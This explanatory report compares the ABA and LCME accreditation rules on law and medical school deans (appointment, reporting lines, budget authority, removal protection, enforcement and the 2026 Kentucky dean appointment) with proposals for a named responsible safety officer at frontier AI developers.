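# What accreditation rules for law and medical school deans can teach about a named safety officer at frontier AI developers

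## What are the two accreditors, and what is a named safety officer?

An accreditor is a private body that judges whether a school meets published standards and can withdraw its approval if the school falls short. In the United States, the council that leads the American Bar Association's legal education section (the ABA Council) accredits law schools, and the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits programs that lead to the MD degree. Both set conditions on the dean, the person who runs the school. Similar questions have come up about whether one named person at each company building the most capable AI systems should answer for safety, and who outside the company should set the terms of that job.

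### How accreditation works

The LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026) describes accreditation as "a voluntary, peer-review process" that attests to the quality of an educational program. Peer review means that people from the same line of work judge the program. The LCME publishes 12 standards, each a short statement of what it expects, and lists under each one the elements that reviewers examine. For example, the elements of the standard on leadership and administration include the dean's qualifications and authority.

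A medical school receives its materials about 18 months before a full review and studies itself against the standards. A survey team then visits. Some of its members are "faculty fellows", experienced teachers or administrators nominated by their deans, according to the LCME's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The LCME then decides whether the program complies by considering all the elements under a standard together, which leaves a good deal to judgment.

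Calling accreditation "voluntary" is a little misleading. According to the LCME, students at an American medical school without LCME accreditation cannot take the national licensing examination, and most state boards will not license graduates of such a school. Law schools depend on accreditation somewhat less. Many states admit only graduates of ABA-accredited schools to the bar examination, but the supreme courts of Texas and Florida dropped that requirement in January 2026 (Salkin and Rosenblum, *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education*, 2026).

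### The ABA Council and the LCME

The American Bar Association, the national membership body for lawyers, set up its legal education section in 1893, and the Council began accrediting schools in 1923. It now accredits 197 law schools, fully or provisionally, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Staff Report to the Senior Department Official on Recognition Compliance Issues* (2026). Thirteen are freestanding, meaning they belong to no university. The Council's 21 voting members include law teachers, practicing lawyers, judges, members of the public and a law student.

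The shared name leads people to confuse the Council with the wider association, which takes positions on public policy without the Council's involvement. Daniel Thies, then the Council's chair, said in the ABA Journal's *When it comes to accreditation and the ABA Legal Ed council* that the Council controls its own budget, chooses its own members and is funded entirely by fees from accredited schools. Salkin and Rosenblum note that the association's House of Delegates can comment on a proposed change to the standards, but the Council makes the final decision. The Education Department's staff did not accept that the Council had properly documented its independence, and they recommended that the government stop recognizing the Council.

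The LCME dates from 1942. Its sponsors are the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and the American Medical Association. It too has 21 voting members: 17 medical educators or practicing physicians, two members of the public and two medical students. The sponsors appoint its secretariat but take no part in decisions about particular schools, and the LCME has final authority over its standards, according to the AAMC's *Medical School Accreditation*. The LCME doesn't accredit schools that grant the DO, the osteopathic medical degree, which have a different accreditor, and it stopped accrediting Canadian schools on June 30, 2025.

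### Where a dean sits in a university

An American university's governing board, usually called the trustees or regents, holds final authority and appoints the president. The president runs the university, and a provost under the president oversees academic affairs. The deans usually answer to the provost. Each dean runs one school and is in charge of its faculty, who teach and do research.

Reporting lines vary among schools. Some medical deans answer to a vice president for health affairs. The LCME allows this because it requires only that the dean have "sufficient access" to the president or to the officials with final responsibility for the school. At a medical school with regional campuses, the head of each campus answers to the dean. A freestanding law school has a shorter reporting line because no university is above it.

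The faculty's role also limits a dean's authority. Under the LCME's standards, the faculty define the program's objectives and design the curriculum in detail, and the school must give them a direct part in decisions about the program. A medical dean is therefore responsible for the quality of a program that the faculty largely design.

### Frontier AI developers and the responsible safety officer

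A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy proposals usually define these companies by numerical thresholds. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes covering any company that has used or begun to use at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only a handful of companies would meet both thresholds. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, and wants a regulator to review the computing threshold at fixed intervals.

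People disagree about whether rules should apply to AI models, their uses or the companies themselves. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favor regulating the companies. Accreditors also focus on organizations. The LCME examines a medical school's program, while licensing examinations test individual graduates. Regulating an organization naturally raises the question of who is in charge of it.

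Many frontier AI developers already publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A *responsible safety officer* is a named person who answers for the company's compliance with its safety rules, whatever the person's title. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included an early version of the idea in a two-page legislative proposal in 2025, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Each company would identify "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for implementing and complying with its safety framework. The proposal sets no conditions on the officer's qualifications, whom the officer reports to, or how the officer can be dismissed. ARI's blueprint also has each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework.

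ARI has also published a fictional account of how this might work. A company called Unicorn AI names its Chief Safety Officer in its filing with the government. Federal evaluators later find that a new model is more capable in cyberattacks than the company's tests had shown. The government's lead examiner sends the officer a findings letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan to fix the problems. The story is useful mainly for showing what naming an officer achieves. The regulator knows whom to write to, and nobody at the company can say the letter was someone else's responsibility.

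The post was still rare at AI companies at the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. The researchers graded what companies had written down, so a company could have had such an officer and still scored 0%. ARI notes that California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws.

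### Running, checking, reporting and removal

Stelling and colleagues write that a framework should settle "who does what, and who verifies how it is done". This implies two kinds of job. Someone in a *line role* runs an activity and decides what it does, like a dean who hires professors and sets a school's budget. Someone in a *control role* checks an activity run by another person, like an internal auditor who examines a department's accounts but has no say in what the department buys.

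A *reporting line* connects a person to the superior they answer to. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group. That group could raise its concerns with the company's leadership and board. *Removal protection* is a rule that limits who can dismiss an officer, when or why. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can dismiss them only for cause.

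Both examples come from *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), which uses them together in its argument. OpenAI's chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, in consultation with the board. Membership rotated every year, and the company's framework gave members no protection from removal. The board depended on the group for its information about risk, so the directors were supposed to check the chief executive with the help of people the chief executive had picked. Caputo proposes having the board ratify appointments, protecting members from dismissal, and funding the safety teams with money that does not depend on the company's growth.

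He admits that protected safety staff can slow a company down, and that American courts have been turning against the independent agencies he takes as his model. Removal protection that depends on a board is also only as secure as the board itself, as his own opening example shows. OpenAI's board voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, but within days Altman was back and that board was being replaced.

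The AI proposals don't make clear whether a responsible safety officer would have a line role or a control role. Implementing a safety framework is line work, since somebody has to run the tests and decide on the safeguards. Answering for compliance sounds more like a control role. Anthropic's proposal gives both duties to one officer, who could end up checking their own work. A dean is in a similar position, which is one reason to look at how accreditors handle it.

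Nobody appears to have published a comparison between deans and AI safety officers. Caputo's essay, which discusses central bankers and regulators, comes closest. Sharma (2025), a legal scholar, compares AI engineering with medicine, but she focuses on individual practitioners rather than the people who run institutions. She argues that in a professionalized field, basic errors in building a life-or-death system would count as malpractice.

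### A standards body or a ministry

A *ministry*, such as the US Department of Education, is a government department under a political head. It can impose binding rules and penalties where a statute allows. A *standards body* is an organization outside the ministries that writes requirements and may also assess or certify compliance with them. The ABA Council and the LCME are standards bodies in this sense. A standards body has no police power of its own. It can refuse or withdraw its approval, but this matters only if someone else, such as a licensing board, a court or a customer, cares about the approval.

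People who prefer standards bodies usually cite expertise first. An article in Lawfare argues that judging AI development takes knowledge too deep and too wide for any one agency or court to master, and that engineers are more likely to follow standards they helped write. The second point is also a reason for caution, because people like rules that suit them.

It is harder to argue that private bodies move quickly. The LCME published its current standards in March 2026, and they take effect on July 1, 2027. Before it adds a new requirement, it takes public comments and holds a hearing. That pace suits medical schools, which change slowly. Private bodies may have an advantage in the number of reviewers they can put to work. Even ARI, which wants the government to do the examining, expects that federal staff could not keep up with continuous examination of every developer as the field grows.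 It attributes this to the volume of work, not to a lack of competence.

An accreditor is also further from politics than a minister, because a minister changes with an election while an accreditor's members serve out their terms. But an accreditor that needs the government's approval can quickly lose some of that distance. The ABA Council is still the only federally recognized accreditor of law schools, and a Trump administration official has until December 23, 2026 to decide whether it stays recognized, as Blake (2026) reports in *Law School Accreditation Decision Poses Threat to Veterans, Experts Say*. Republican leaders had spent months calling the bar association "woke".

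The main reason to distrust a standards body is capture, meaning that the people under the rules come to control them. In a 1995 antitrust suit, the Justice Department alleged that legal educators dominated the writing and enforcement of law school accreditation standards and used them to push up faculty salaries. The bar association settled the next year, and in 2006 it acknowledged violating six provisions of the settlement and paid $185,000. Deans still sit on the Council and its committees, Rodriguez points out in *ABA accreditation reform*, and they also represent their schools before it. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so far fewer outsiders would know the work than in law, and the risk of capture would be greater. ARI would let private verifiers help with examinations only once their market is robust enough to resist capture, and it sees no healthy market today.

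The other worry is that sanctions are weak, but the record in law is better than a skeptic might expect. In Conway's *What Is the Future of Law School Accreditation?* (2026), an interview at the end of Thies's term, Thies counts nine schools that closed or lost accreditation over about a decade after the Council acted against them. All nine were admitting too many students with poor prospects of passing the bar. Thies is not a neutral source, and his count combines schools that lost approval with schools that closed, perhaps partly for other reasons. Still, nine is a substantial number compared with the 197 schools accredited now.

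Law schools fear losing accreditation because their graduates may then be unable to practice. AI companies have no graduates who need licenses, so a standards body for AI would need another way to influence developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models, which could be very valuable to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

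## What do the accreditation rules require of a dean?

The ABA Council requires a law school to have a full-time dean, but since 2014 it has not specified whom the dean answers to. The LCME doesn't require a medical school's dean to serve full-time. One LCME rule mentions the governing board, but it concerns who appoints senior staff, and the LCME has dropped it from the edition that takes effect in July 2027. The common summary that both accreditors require a full-time dean who answers to a governing board is therefore mostly wrong today. It is closest to an older ABA rule, which may be where it started.

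### The law dean under Standard 203

The Council's rule on deans, Standard 203, has three clauses followed by three "interpretations". *Dean Search Process* (DiPaola, 2026), a set of slides for the University of Kentucky's trustees, quotes the rule in full. The wording is identical in the American Bar Association's *ABA Standards and Rules of Procedure for Approval of Law Schools* (2014).

Clause (a) requires a law school to employ a full-time dean with the "authority and support necessary" to do the job. The 2014 edition defines the dean as the school's chief administrative officer and counts acting and interim deans as deans. It doesn't define full-time service for a dean, but it defines a full-time faculty member as someone whose main job is at the law school, who spends nearly all working time on that job during the academic year, and whose outside work doesn't unduly interfere with it.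 Presumably a dean has to meet a similar test. A school with several locations may have one dean for all of them.

The phrase "authority and support necessary" is just as open to interpretation. The Council has no list of powers that every dean must hold, so the authority and support a dean needs depend on the dean's responsibilities, most of which the university decides.

Clause (b) requires the dean to be a tenured member of the faculty "except in extraordinary circumstances". Tenure is a permanent academic appointment that a university can end only for serious reasons, such as misconduct. The deanship is a separate appointment, and a dean who steps down commonly goes back to teaching. Standard 203 has no other test of qualifications, but tenure serves as a rough one because a tenured professor has usually passed a review by other professors.

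The Council doesn't define "extraordinary circumstances" in Standard 203. The same phrase appears in Standard 107, which covers variances, or permissions to depart from a standard. In the 2014 text, a school that wants a variance on this ground must apply to the Council and show that compliance would cause extreme hardship, that the departure fits the general purposes of the standards, and that the benefits outweigh any harm. A variance lasts for a fixed term. Clause 203(b) requires no application and sets no test or time limit. On its face, it lets a university decide for itself that its circumstances are extraordinary and defend the decision later if the Council asks, as the University of Kentucky found in 2026.

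Under clause (c), the university chooses the dean, or the governing board does if the law school is freestanding. At a university law school, a president or provost can therefore choose the dean on the university's behalf, and the trustees need not do it themselves. Whoever chooses must have and follow a procedure that gives the faculty "meaningful involvement", which doesn't entitle them to a binding vote.

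Interpretation 203-1 is the closest thing to a faculty veto. Under it, a university should not appoint or reappoint a dean over the stated objection of a substantial majority of the faculty, unless it has good cause. The Council does not specify how large a substantial majority must be or define good cause.

It's also unclear how binding an interpretation is. In the American Bar Association's *ABA Standards and Rules of Procedure for Approval of Law Schools* (2011), interpretations had "the same force and effect as a Standard", although the few provisions worded with "should" were only goals. The 2014 edition describes interpretations as "additional guidance", as does the 2019 edition (American Bar Association, 2019). Lewis (2015), who chaired the committee that drafted the 2014 revision, writes that it turned some interpretations into standards because they were standards in substance. The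 rule on faculty objections stayed an interpretation, so a university that overrides its faculty is departing from guidance that is worded with "should" and has an exception for good cause.

Interpretations 203-2 and 203-3 cover interim deans. A university should consult the faculty meaningfully before appointing one, which is a lighter duty than involving them in the appointment of a permanent dean. If it extends an interim dean's service beyond two years, the extension counts as a regular appointment and the full procedure applies. This stops a university from bypassing the faculty by keeping an "interim" dean indefinitely. But the two-year limit seems to apply to one person's service, so read literally, it would not cover a series of interim deans who each served less than two years.

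### Shared authority and the law school's budget

The Council gives few powers to the dean alone. Under Standard 201, as adopted in 2014, the dean and the faculty together have primary responsibility for the curriculum, teaching methods, admissions and academic standards. They also jointly recommend whom to hire, promote and tenure. Each must have "a significant role in determining educational policy", so neither can exclude the other, but the school can decide how to divide the work.

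Standard 201 also limits the university. Its policies must be consistent with the accreditation standards, and the law school must have separate policies where it needs them to comply. To guard against interference, the 2011-12 edition made it a violation to admit a student without the approval of the law school's dean and faculty. At a freestanding school, the board must make sure the school complies.

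The dean has less control over money. Under Standard 202, the law school must have enough resources to run its program, and it must be able to present its budget recommendations to the university's administration before the governing board adopts the budget. The administration can still cut the budget. At least once a year, the university must also account for what it charges the law school and for any law school revenue it spends elsewhere.

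Before 2014, the Council recommended, but did not require, that a university make the revenue a law school generated available to that school. The annual accounting replaced this recommendation. A law dean can now find out where the money went, but has no claim to it under Standard 202 unless the school's finances are bad enough to harm the program or put compliance at risk.

### How the old reporting rule disappeared

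Standard 206 in the 2011-12 edition, the rule behind the common summary, required a law school to have a full-time dean chosen by "the governing board or its designee, to whom the dean shall be responsible". "To whom" can refer to either the board or its designee, so even this rule didn't require every dean to answer to the board. If the trustees authorized the provost to choose the dean, the dean could answer to the provost.

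The summary was accurate only for freestanding schools. A separate interpretation made the dean of such a school responsible to its governing board. The dean could sit on the board but was not supposed to chair it.

Both provisions were dropped in a review of all the standards that ran from 2008 to 2014. According to the American Bar Association's archive of proposed changes, the Council put Chapter 2, which contains the rules on deans, out for comment in March 2013. That August, it asked for comments on the dean's tenure clause and the chapter on faculty. The archive lists about 40 comments on the faculty chapter, including one from a coalition of 634 professors, and only two on Chapter 2. The new standards took effect on August 12, 2014 (American Bar Association, 2014), but site visits in 2014-15 still relied mostly on the old ones.

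It is harder to establish why the Council dropped the phrase. Lewis doesn't discuss it in his account of the major changes. He says the review's general aims included more flexibility for schools and more objective rules, and that the Council removed some provisions because they seemed unenforceable, unnecessary, unclear or repetitive. At least two of those reasons could apply to the reporting phrase, though this is a guess. The phrase didn't make clear who "whom" was, and it was arguably unnecessary because universities settle their own reporting lines. The memo that accompanied the March 2013 draft is the most likely place to find a stated reason. The near silence on Chapter 2 suggests that few people in legal education thought the phrase mattered much.

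The Council also debated whether to keep requiring tenure for faculty, the ABA Journal reported. One member, a retired brigadier general named Brooks, wanted to drop the requirement and warned that the Council would otherwise face the same question in ten years. Another, the law professor Edwin Butterfoss, at first thought the requirement was unnecessary but decided that nobody had made the case for changing it. No proposal won a majority. The wording of the dean's tenure clause, including its exception, did not change in the review.

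The Council's 2014 revision in effect stopped regulating whom the dean answers to, but it strengthened the rule on how a university selects the dean. The old Standard 206 required the faculty to advise and make recommendations to whoever was choosing the dean. Standard 203 requires the university to have a selection procedure and follow it. That is easier to check, because an accreditor can compare the procedure with what happened.

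The number 206 can mislead anyone who looks this up, because in 2014 it was reassigned to a standard on diversity. The Council repealed that standard in 2026 by a vote of 10 to 6, according to MLex's *ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard*. The repeal did not concern deans. In November 2026 the Council voted to relax more rules, this time on online credits and courses taught by full-time faculty, according to Law360's *ABA Council Backs Law School Course, Faculty Rule Changes*.

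### The medical dean in 2026-27

The LCME dates its editions by the academic year of the reviews they apply to. It published the 2026-27 edition in March 2025, and that edition took effect on July 1, 2026. The newer edition, from March 2026, contains next year's rules and is not yet in force.

Element 2.1 of the LCME's standards for 2026-27 requires a medical school's senior administrative staff and faculty to hold their appointments "by, or on the authority of, the governing board". UMass Chan Medical School's *Standard 2* reproduces the same sentence from an earlier edition. The element presumably covers the dean, and "on the authority of" lets a board delegate the decision. The rule concerns the source of the appointment, so a dean whom the trustees formally appoint can still report to a provost or a vice president every day.

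Under LCME Element 2.2, the dean must have the education, training and experience to lead the school effectively in medical education, scholarship, patient care and its other missions. The ABA Council has no such rule. The LCME doesn't explicitly require the dean to be a physician or to have tenure.

Element 2.3 has two parts. The first requires that the dean have "sufficient" access to the university president, or to another official with final responsibility for the school, to do the job. A dean who reports to a vice president can satisfy the rule if the dean can take a problem past the vice president when necessary. For someone with unwelcome news, that access can be more useful than a formal reporting line. The LCME doesn't specify how often the dean must be able to reach the president, or whether the dean can see the president alone.

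The second part requires only a clear definition of the dean's authority and responsibility for the educational program, so a university could define that authority narrowly. Element 5.2 sets a minimum by requiring that deans have "sufficient resources and budgetary authority" to fulfill their responsibility for the program's quality and sustainability. This is considerably stronger than the law school's right to present recommendations, because the medical dean must have some power over money. The school must also have bylaws or similar documents that describe the responsibilities of the dean and the faculty.

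Element 2.5 of the LCME's standard on leadership covers regional campuses. It makes the dean responsible for the quality of the program and for adequate faculty at every campus, and it requires the head of each campus to report to the dean. This is the only reporting line in the standard, which sets no line from the dean to anyone else. A distant campus with its own leadership could diverge from the main program, so the rule makes one person responsible for the whole program.

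These elements do not require a full-time dean. Element 2.4 comes closest, requiring that associate and assistant deans, leaders of organizational units and other senior staff be able to commit the time needed for the school's missions, but it does not list the dean. The broader standard requires leaders to have enough time. A reviewer could apply that to a dean with too many jobs, but it still allows one person to run a medical school and a hospital system at once.

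### What the LCME is taking out

The leadership section of the 2027-28 edition has no element 2.1. The LCME says such gaps exist because it is reworking its standards and has deleted or merged some elements, but it gives no separate reason for this one. The deletion may change little in practice, because a university's trustees hold final authority over appointments whether or not an accreditor requires it. But from July 2027, no LCME element on the dean will mention a governing board. The elements on qualifications, access, budget and regional campuses remain.

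A draft from July 2026 goes further and has no element on the dean's qualifications. It refers to access to "leadership charged with final responsibility for the medical school", without mentioning the university president, and it drops the word "sufficient". The draft would apply to reviews in 2028-29, but the wording could still change before the LCME publishes the final version, which it plans to do in March 2027.

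The draft also gives the dean a smaller role in policymaking. Under the current text, the dean and a committee of administrators and faculty representatives "determine the governance and policymaking processes within their purview", while under the draft, the dean and an advisory committee "consider the potential impact" of policies across the school's missions. The draft's governance standard also lacks the current element on conflicts of interest, which covers board members and anyone else who takes part in decisions about the program.

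Parts of the draft would strengthen the dean's position. The definition of the dean's authority would have to cover the whole medical school, not only its educational program. The dean would also gain access to officials at the hospitals and clinics where students train, which could help a good deal because much of a medical student's education happens in places the school may not own. The rules on the dean's budgetary authority and on regional campuses would stay almost unchanged.

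The table compares the two ABA editions with the three LCME texts. The column for the ABA since 2014 combines Standards 201 and 202 as adopted in 2014 with Standard 203, which still had the same wording in 2026.

| Feature | ABA, 2011-12 | ABA, since 2014 | LCME, 2026-27 (in force) | LCME, 2027-28 | LCME draft, 2028-29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time service | Required | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
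| Selection | By the governing board or its designee, with faculty advice | By the university or the law school's board, with meaningful faculty involvement | By the governing board or on its authority | No rule | No rule |
| Reporting line | To the board or its designee | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Access to leaders | No rule | No rule | Sufficient access to the president or another official with final responsibility | Almost the same | Access to leadership with final responsibility, and to officials of clinical affiliates |
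| Budget | School presents recommendations | School presents recommendations and receives a yearly accounting | Sufficient resources and budgetary authority | Same | Resources and budgetary authority needed for the job |
| Tenure | Required except in extraordinary circumstances | Same | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Qualifications | None beyond tenure | None beyond tenure | Education, training and experience | Same | No element for the dean |
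| Removal | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### Does any clause protect the office?

The last row matters most to anyone looking for a model of independence. The rules on deans in these texts don't limit who can dismiss a dean, when, or for what reason, and they set no minimum term. A university could dismiss its law dean mid-term for refusing to admit weaker students and still comply with Standard 203, as long as it followed a proper procedure in choosing the next dean. Governors of the Federal Reserve have much stronger protection against dismissal.

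Interpretation 203-1 covers reappointment, but it only restrains a university that wants to keep a dean whom the faculty oppose. It does not protect a dean whom the president wants to remove, because the university can decline to renew even a dean whom the faculty admire without violating it.

Some clauses protect the office indirectly. A university that kept a dean but took away the staff and powers the job needs would have trouble showing that the dean had the "authority and support necessary" under Standard 203, or the budgetary authority that the LCME requires. The selection rules also make it harder to replace an inconvenient dean with a compliant one, since the faculty must have a part in choosing the successor. But this effect is delayed, because after dismissing a dean, a university can install an interim with only a consultation for up to two years, long enough to push through a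 contested budget or admissions policy.

The accreditor may not hear about a dismissal promptly, either. Element 5.12 of the LCME's current text lists changes that a medical school must report, including large changes in enrollment, cuts in resources and major revisions of the curriculum, but it does not list the dismissal of a dean.

There is a reasonable case for leaving deans unprotected from removal. A dean has a line role, and a university needs to be able to replace one who runs a school badly without first proving misconduct. Both accreditors judge a program, so they care whether a capable person has enough authority to run it, not whether a particular person stays. The case is weaker for an officer in a control role, whose main value may be in objecting to what the people in charge want to do.

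Tenure is the closest either set of rules comes to protecting a dean personally. A dismissed dean who has tenure loses the office and the extra pay and power that came with it, but keeps a professor's job. That makes defying a provost less risky, and some deans probably do speak more freely because of it, but tenure can't keep a dean in a position to stop anything. The LCME doesn't guarantee medical deans even tenure. It requires medical schools to give every faculty member written terms of dismissal, which would cover a dean's professorship if the dean has one, but it has no matching rule for the deanship.

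The exception clause in Standard 203 can remove this protection too. A law dean appointed under "extraordinary circumstances" may have no tenured post to return to, and would then depend entirely on the goodwill of the officials who appointed the dean. Those officials also decide, at least at first, whether the circumstances are extraordinary.

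## How are the dean rules enforced, and what happened when one was tested?

Universities appoint law and medical deans without advance approval from the accreditor, which usually looks at the appointment later, as one item in a review of the whole school. The accreditor can press the university to change course but cannot cancel the appointment. The University of Kentucky tested this arrangement in 2026, when its provost chose a federal judge as law dean despite strong objections from the law faculty. The judge was still dean in December, and the ABA Council had taken no public action.

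### From self-study to withdrawal

Law and medical schools go through the same sequence of self-study, visit and decision. A school answers written questions in advance, and it can correct errors in the visitors' report before the ABA Council or the LCME decides whether the school complies.

Full reviews of established schools come about every ten years in law and every eight in medicine, so some deans take office and leave without a reviewer considering their appointment. Between full reviews, both accreditors can learn of problems through complaints, and the Council can also learn of them from the data law schools send it every year.

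If a school falls short, the accreditor usually starts by asking for more information or a follow-up report. It can then make a formal finding of noncompliance and set a deadline to fix the problem. The heavier sanctions are probation and, as a last step, withdrawal of accreditation, which the school can appeal. Under federal regulations that took effect in 2020, a law or medical school normally has no more than four years to comply, and a school on probation must tell its current and prospective students within seven business days.

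The Council can publicize a problem well before it withdraws approval. Above the Law's *Law Schools Fight Back Following Accreditation Woes* (2019) describes two law schools that received public notices. One notice concerned Western New England's present and expected finances. The school's dean, Sudha Setty, replied that the entering class and the budget had both grown, and she suspected that the Council doubted the school's data. The Council also found the University of Louisville's law school out of compliance with three sections of the rule on resources. ABA Journal's *Law school found out of compliance with program resources standard* reports that the dean said nobody had told the school why. If he was right, other schools couldn't have learned much from the finding either.

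Schools take these notices seriously enough to sue over them. Cooley Law School in Michigan asked a federal court to make the American Bar Association retract a public notice about its accreditation status. The judge refused because a retraction would harm people then applying to law school, as ABA Journal's *Cooley Law School loses request for temporary restraining order* reports.

The Western New England and Louisville cases were about money. The nine schools that Thies counted as closing or losing accreditation had admissions problems. There is no well-known case of a law school losing accreditation because of how its university chose a dean.

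### How reviewers judge "sufficient access"

A rule that a dean must have "sufficient" access to the president leaves reviewers to decide how much is enough. The Committee on Accreditation of Canadian Medical Schools (CACMS), whose standards share much of the LCME's wording, publishes forms that show how reviewers decide.

In its self-study form for 2027-28, CACMS splits the element on the dean's access and authority into two requirements. To show that the dean has sufficient access to the president or another responsible official, the school must supply an organizational chart that includes the deans of the other schools and "describe and comment on the sufficiency" of the access. To show that the dean's authority is clear, it supplies the dean's official position description.

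The visitors fill in a matching document, CACMS's *Standard 2 Element Evaluation Forms*. For each requirement they tick "met", "not met" or "unsure" and write down their evidence. They then rate the whole element satisfactory, satisfactory with a need for monitoring, or unsatisfactory. Either of the two lower ratings requires a written finding. The middle rating might apply to a dean who sees the president often, but only because they are friends. The visitors also record whether the school has had problems with the same element at or since its last full visit, which makes repeated failures easy to spot.

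CACMS allows only two ratings, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, for the element on who appoints the dean. That makes sense because an appointment either rests on the governing board's authority or doesn't, while access is a matter of degree.

This method's weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the school and its university. CACMS doesn't ask how often the dean meets the president, whether they meet alone, or whether the president has ever refused a meeting. A dean with poor access would have to admit it in a document that the president may well read. The organizational chart would look the same whether the dean's access was good or poor, though visitors who interview the dean might hear a franker account.

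The Association of American Law Schools (AALS), a membership body, surveyed law deans on how often they met with university leaders. *American Law School Dean Study* (Allum, Kempner and Areen, 2022) reports that 58% of deans met with the provost once or twice a month and 29% met weekly. About half saw the university's president only a few times a year, and 7% did so weekly. The ABA Council has no rule on a law dean's access, but figures like these would give a reviewer of medical schools a firmer basis for judging a dean's access than an adjective does.

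### What the figures on deans can and can't show

The AALS survey covered deans serving in spring 2021 and former deans who had served between 2010 and 2020. About three-quarters responded. Among sitting deans, 85% reported to a provost or similar officer, 8% to a president or chancellor, and 7% to a governing board. That last figure is close to the share of law schools that are freestanding. Few law deans, then, answer to a board unless their school is not part of a university.

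Sitting deans had held their current job for an average of 4.7 years, and former deans had served for an average of 7.4 years in total. The second number is a better guide to how long deans last because the sitting deans were still serving. At that average, roughly one law school in seven gets a new dean each year, and the true rate is probably higher because some people's totals cover more than one deanship. In 2026, an AALS database listed Joseph Kearney of Marquette University as the longest-serving current dean, with 23 years.

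Allum and colleagues found that 82% of deans also had a contract, and that nearly three-quarters of those contracts ran for at least five years. A contract may do more to keep a dean in office than any accreditation rule, since neither accreditor limits dismissal. However, a university can write a contract that lets it end the deanship early.

These numbers can't be used to tell whether the accreditation rules make deans more effective or more secure, because every ABA-accredited law school is under the same Standard 203 and there are no similar schools without the rule to compare them with. For example, 79% of the former deans who were still working had returned to the faculty, which tenure makes possible. But 81% of deans came from academia, and many of them would presumably have had tenure even if the Council hadn't asked for it.

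Sanctions against medical schools would be just as hard to interpret. If schools on probation had more citations about their leadership than other schools, poor leadership might have caused their problems. But a shortage of money could both drive out a good dean and damage the curriculum, and a dean might leave because probation looked likely. Visitors who have already found many faults may also be readier to blame the dean.

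A better test would be to compare law deans' reporting lines before and after 2014, when the Council dropped its rule on them, or medical deans' appointments before and after July 2027, when the LCME drops its element on the governing board. If nothing changed, the old rules probably just matched what universities were already doing. Kentucky also offers a detailed public record of what one university did when a rule on deans conflicted with its plans.

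### Kentucky's third search

DiPaola, the University of Kentucky's provost, told the trustees that the university's law school, the J. David Rosenberg College of Law, began one search for a dean in October 2023 and another in September 2024. Both searches ended with an interim dean. According to Above the Law, the last permanent dean, Mary Davis, stepped down in 2024. A single interim dean serving continuously since then would have reached the two-year limit in Interpretation 203-3 during 2026.

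The third search began in August 2025, with a search firm and a 14-member advisory committee. Seven members were listed as faculty, five of them from the law school. The university interviewed 14 candidates by video and seven in person, then brought four to campus in January and early February 2026. Three of the four, Michael Higdon, Mary Graw Leary and Milena Sterio, worked at other law schools. The fourth was Gregory Van Tatenhove, who had been a federal district judge in Kentucky for about 20 years. He had earlier been the US attorney for the same district and chief of staff to a Republican congressman. He had graduated from the law school and taught there part-time.

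After the campus visits, the law faculty met informally. Two associate deans, Joshua Douglas and Beau Steenken, then emailed the provost and others running the search to say that a "substantial majority" of the faculty found the first three candidates acceptable and the fourth, Van Tatenhove, unacceptable, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *UK faculty opposed naming federal judge dean of law school* (2026). The faculty thought he lacked the experience in academic administration that the university had advertised for. They also thought he didn't qualify for tenure, partly because he had no record of scholarship.

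The phrase "substantial majority" comes from Interpretation 203-1, so the associate deans had in effect told the provost, before he chose, that he would need good cause to appoint Van Tatenhove. Because the meeting was informal, there was still some room to dispute how many professors objected and how strongly.

DiPaola responded to the email by calling more than ten law professors to find out whether Van Tatenhove had broader support, and he held another town hall at the law school. There he asked whether the faculty would support their new dean even if they disagreed with the selection, and he later reported that "multiple agreed". That is weak evidence of consent, because a professor can promise to work with a new dean and still think the university picked the wrong person.

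On March 6, 2026, the university announced that DiPaola had chosen Van Tatenhove. Its spokesperson, Jay Blanton, said that faculty, staff, students, university leaders and the school's advisory board had all had a say. He also defended the judge's scholarship, saying that an appeals court had "effectively peer-reviewed" hundreds of his opinions and upheld more than 80% of them. This was the least convincing part of the university's case, because an appeals court decides whether a judge handled a case correctly, not whether a scholar has added to knowledge of the law.

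There were better arguments for the appointment. Blanton pointed out that David Levi, another former federal judge, had led Duke's law school from 2007 to 2018. This supports the view that a judge can run a law school, but it doesn't settle the tenure question, which depends on whether Duke also gave Levi a tenured post. Above the Law quoted a departing Kentucky professor who said that Davis, the last permanent dean, hadn't published legal scholarship in decades. Joe Patrice, who wrote the article, thought Van Tatenhove was more than qualified to run a law school and that nobody should read the standards as barring a federal judge. He still thought the university was wrong, because a faculty that can't choose its own dean should at least be able to reject one.

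Even the faculty seemed less hostile than the email might suggest. Douglas Michael, a law professor, said that Van Tatenhove didn't meet the posted qualifications but that he was "wildly hopeful" the new dean would succeed.

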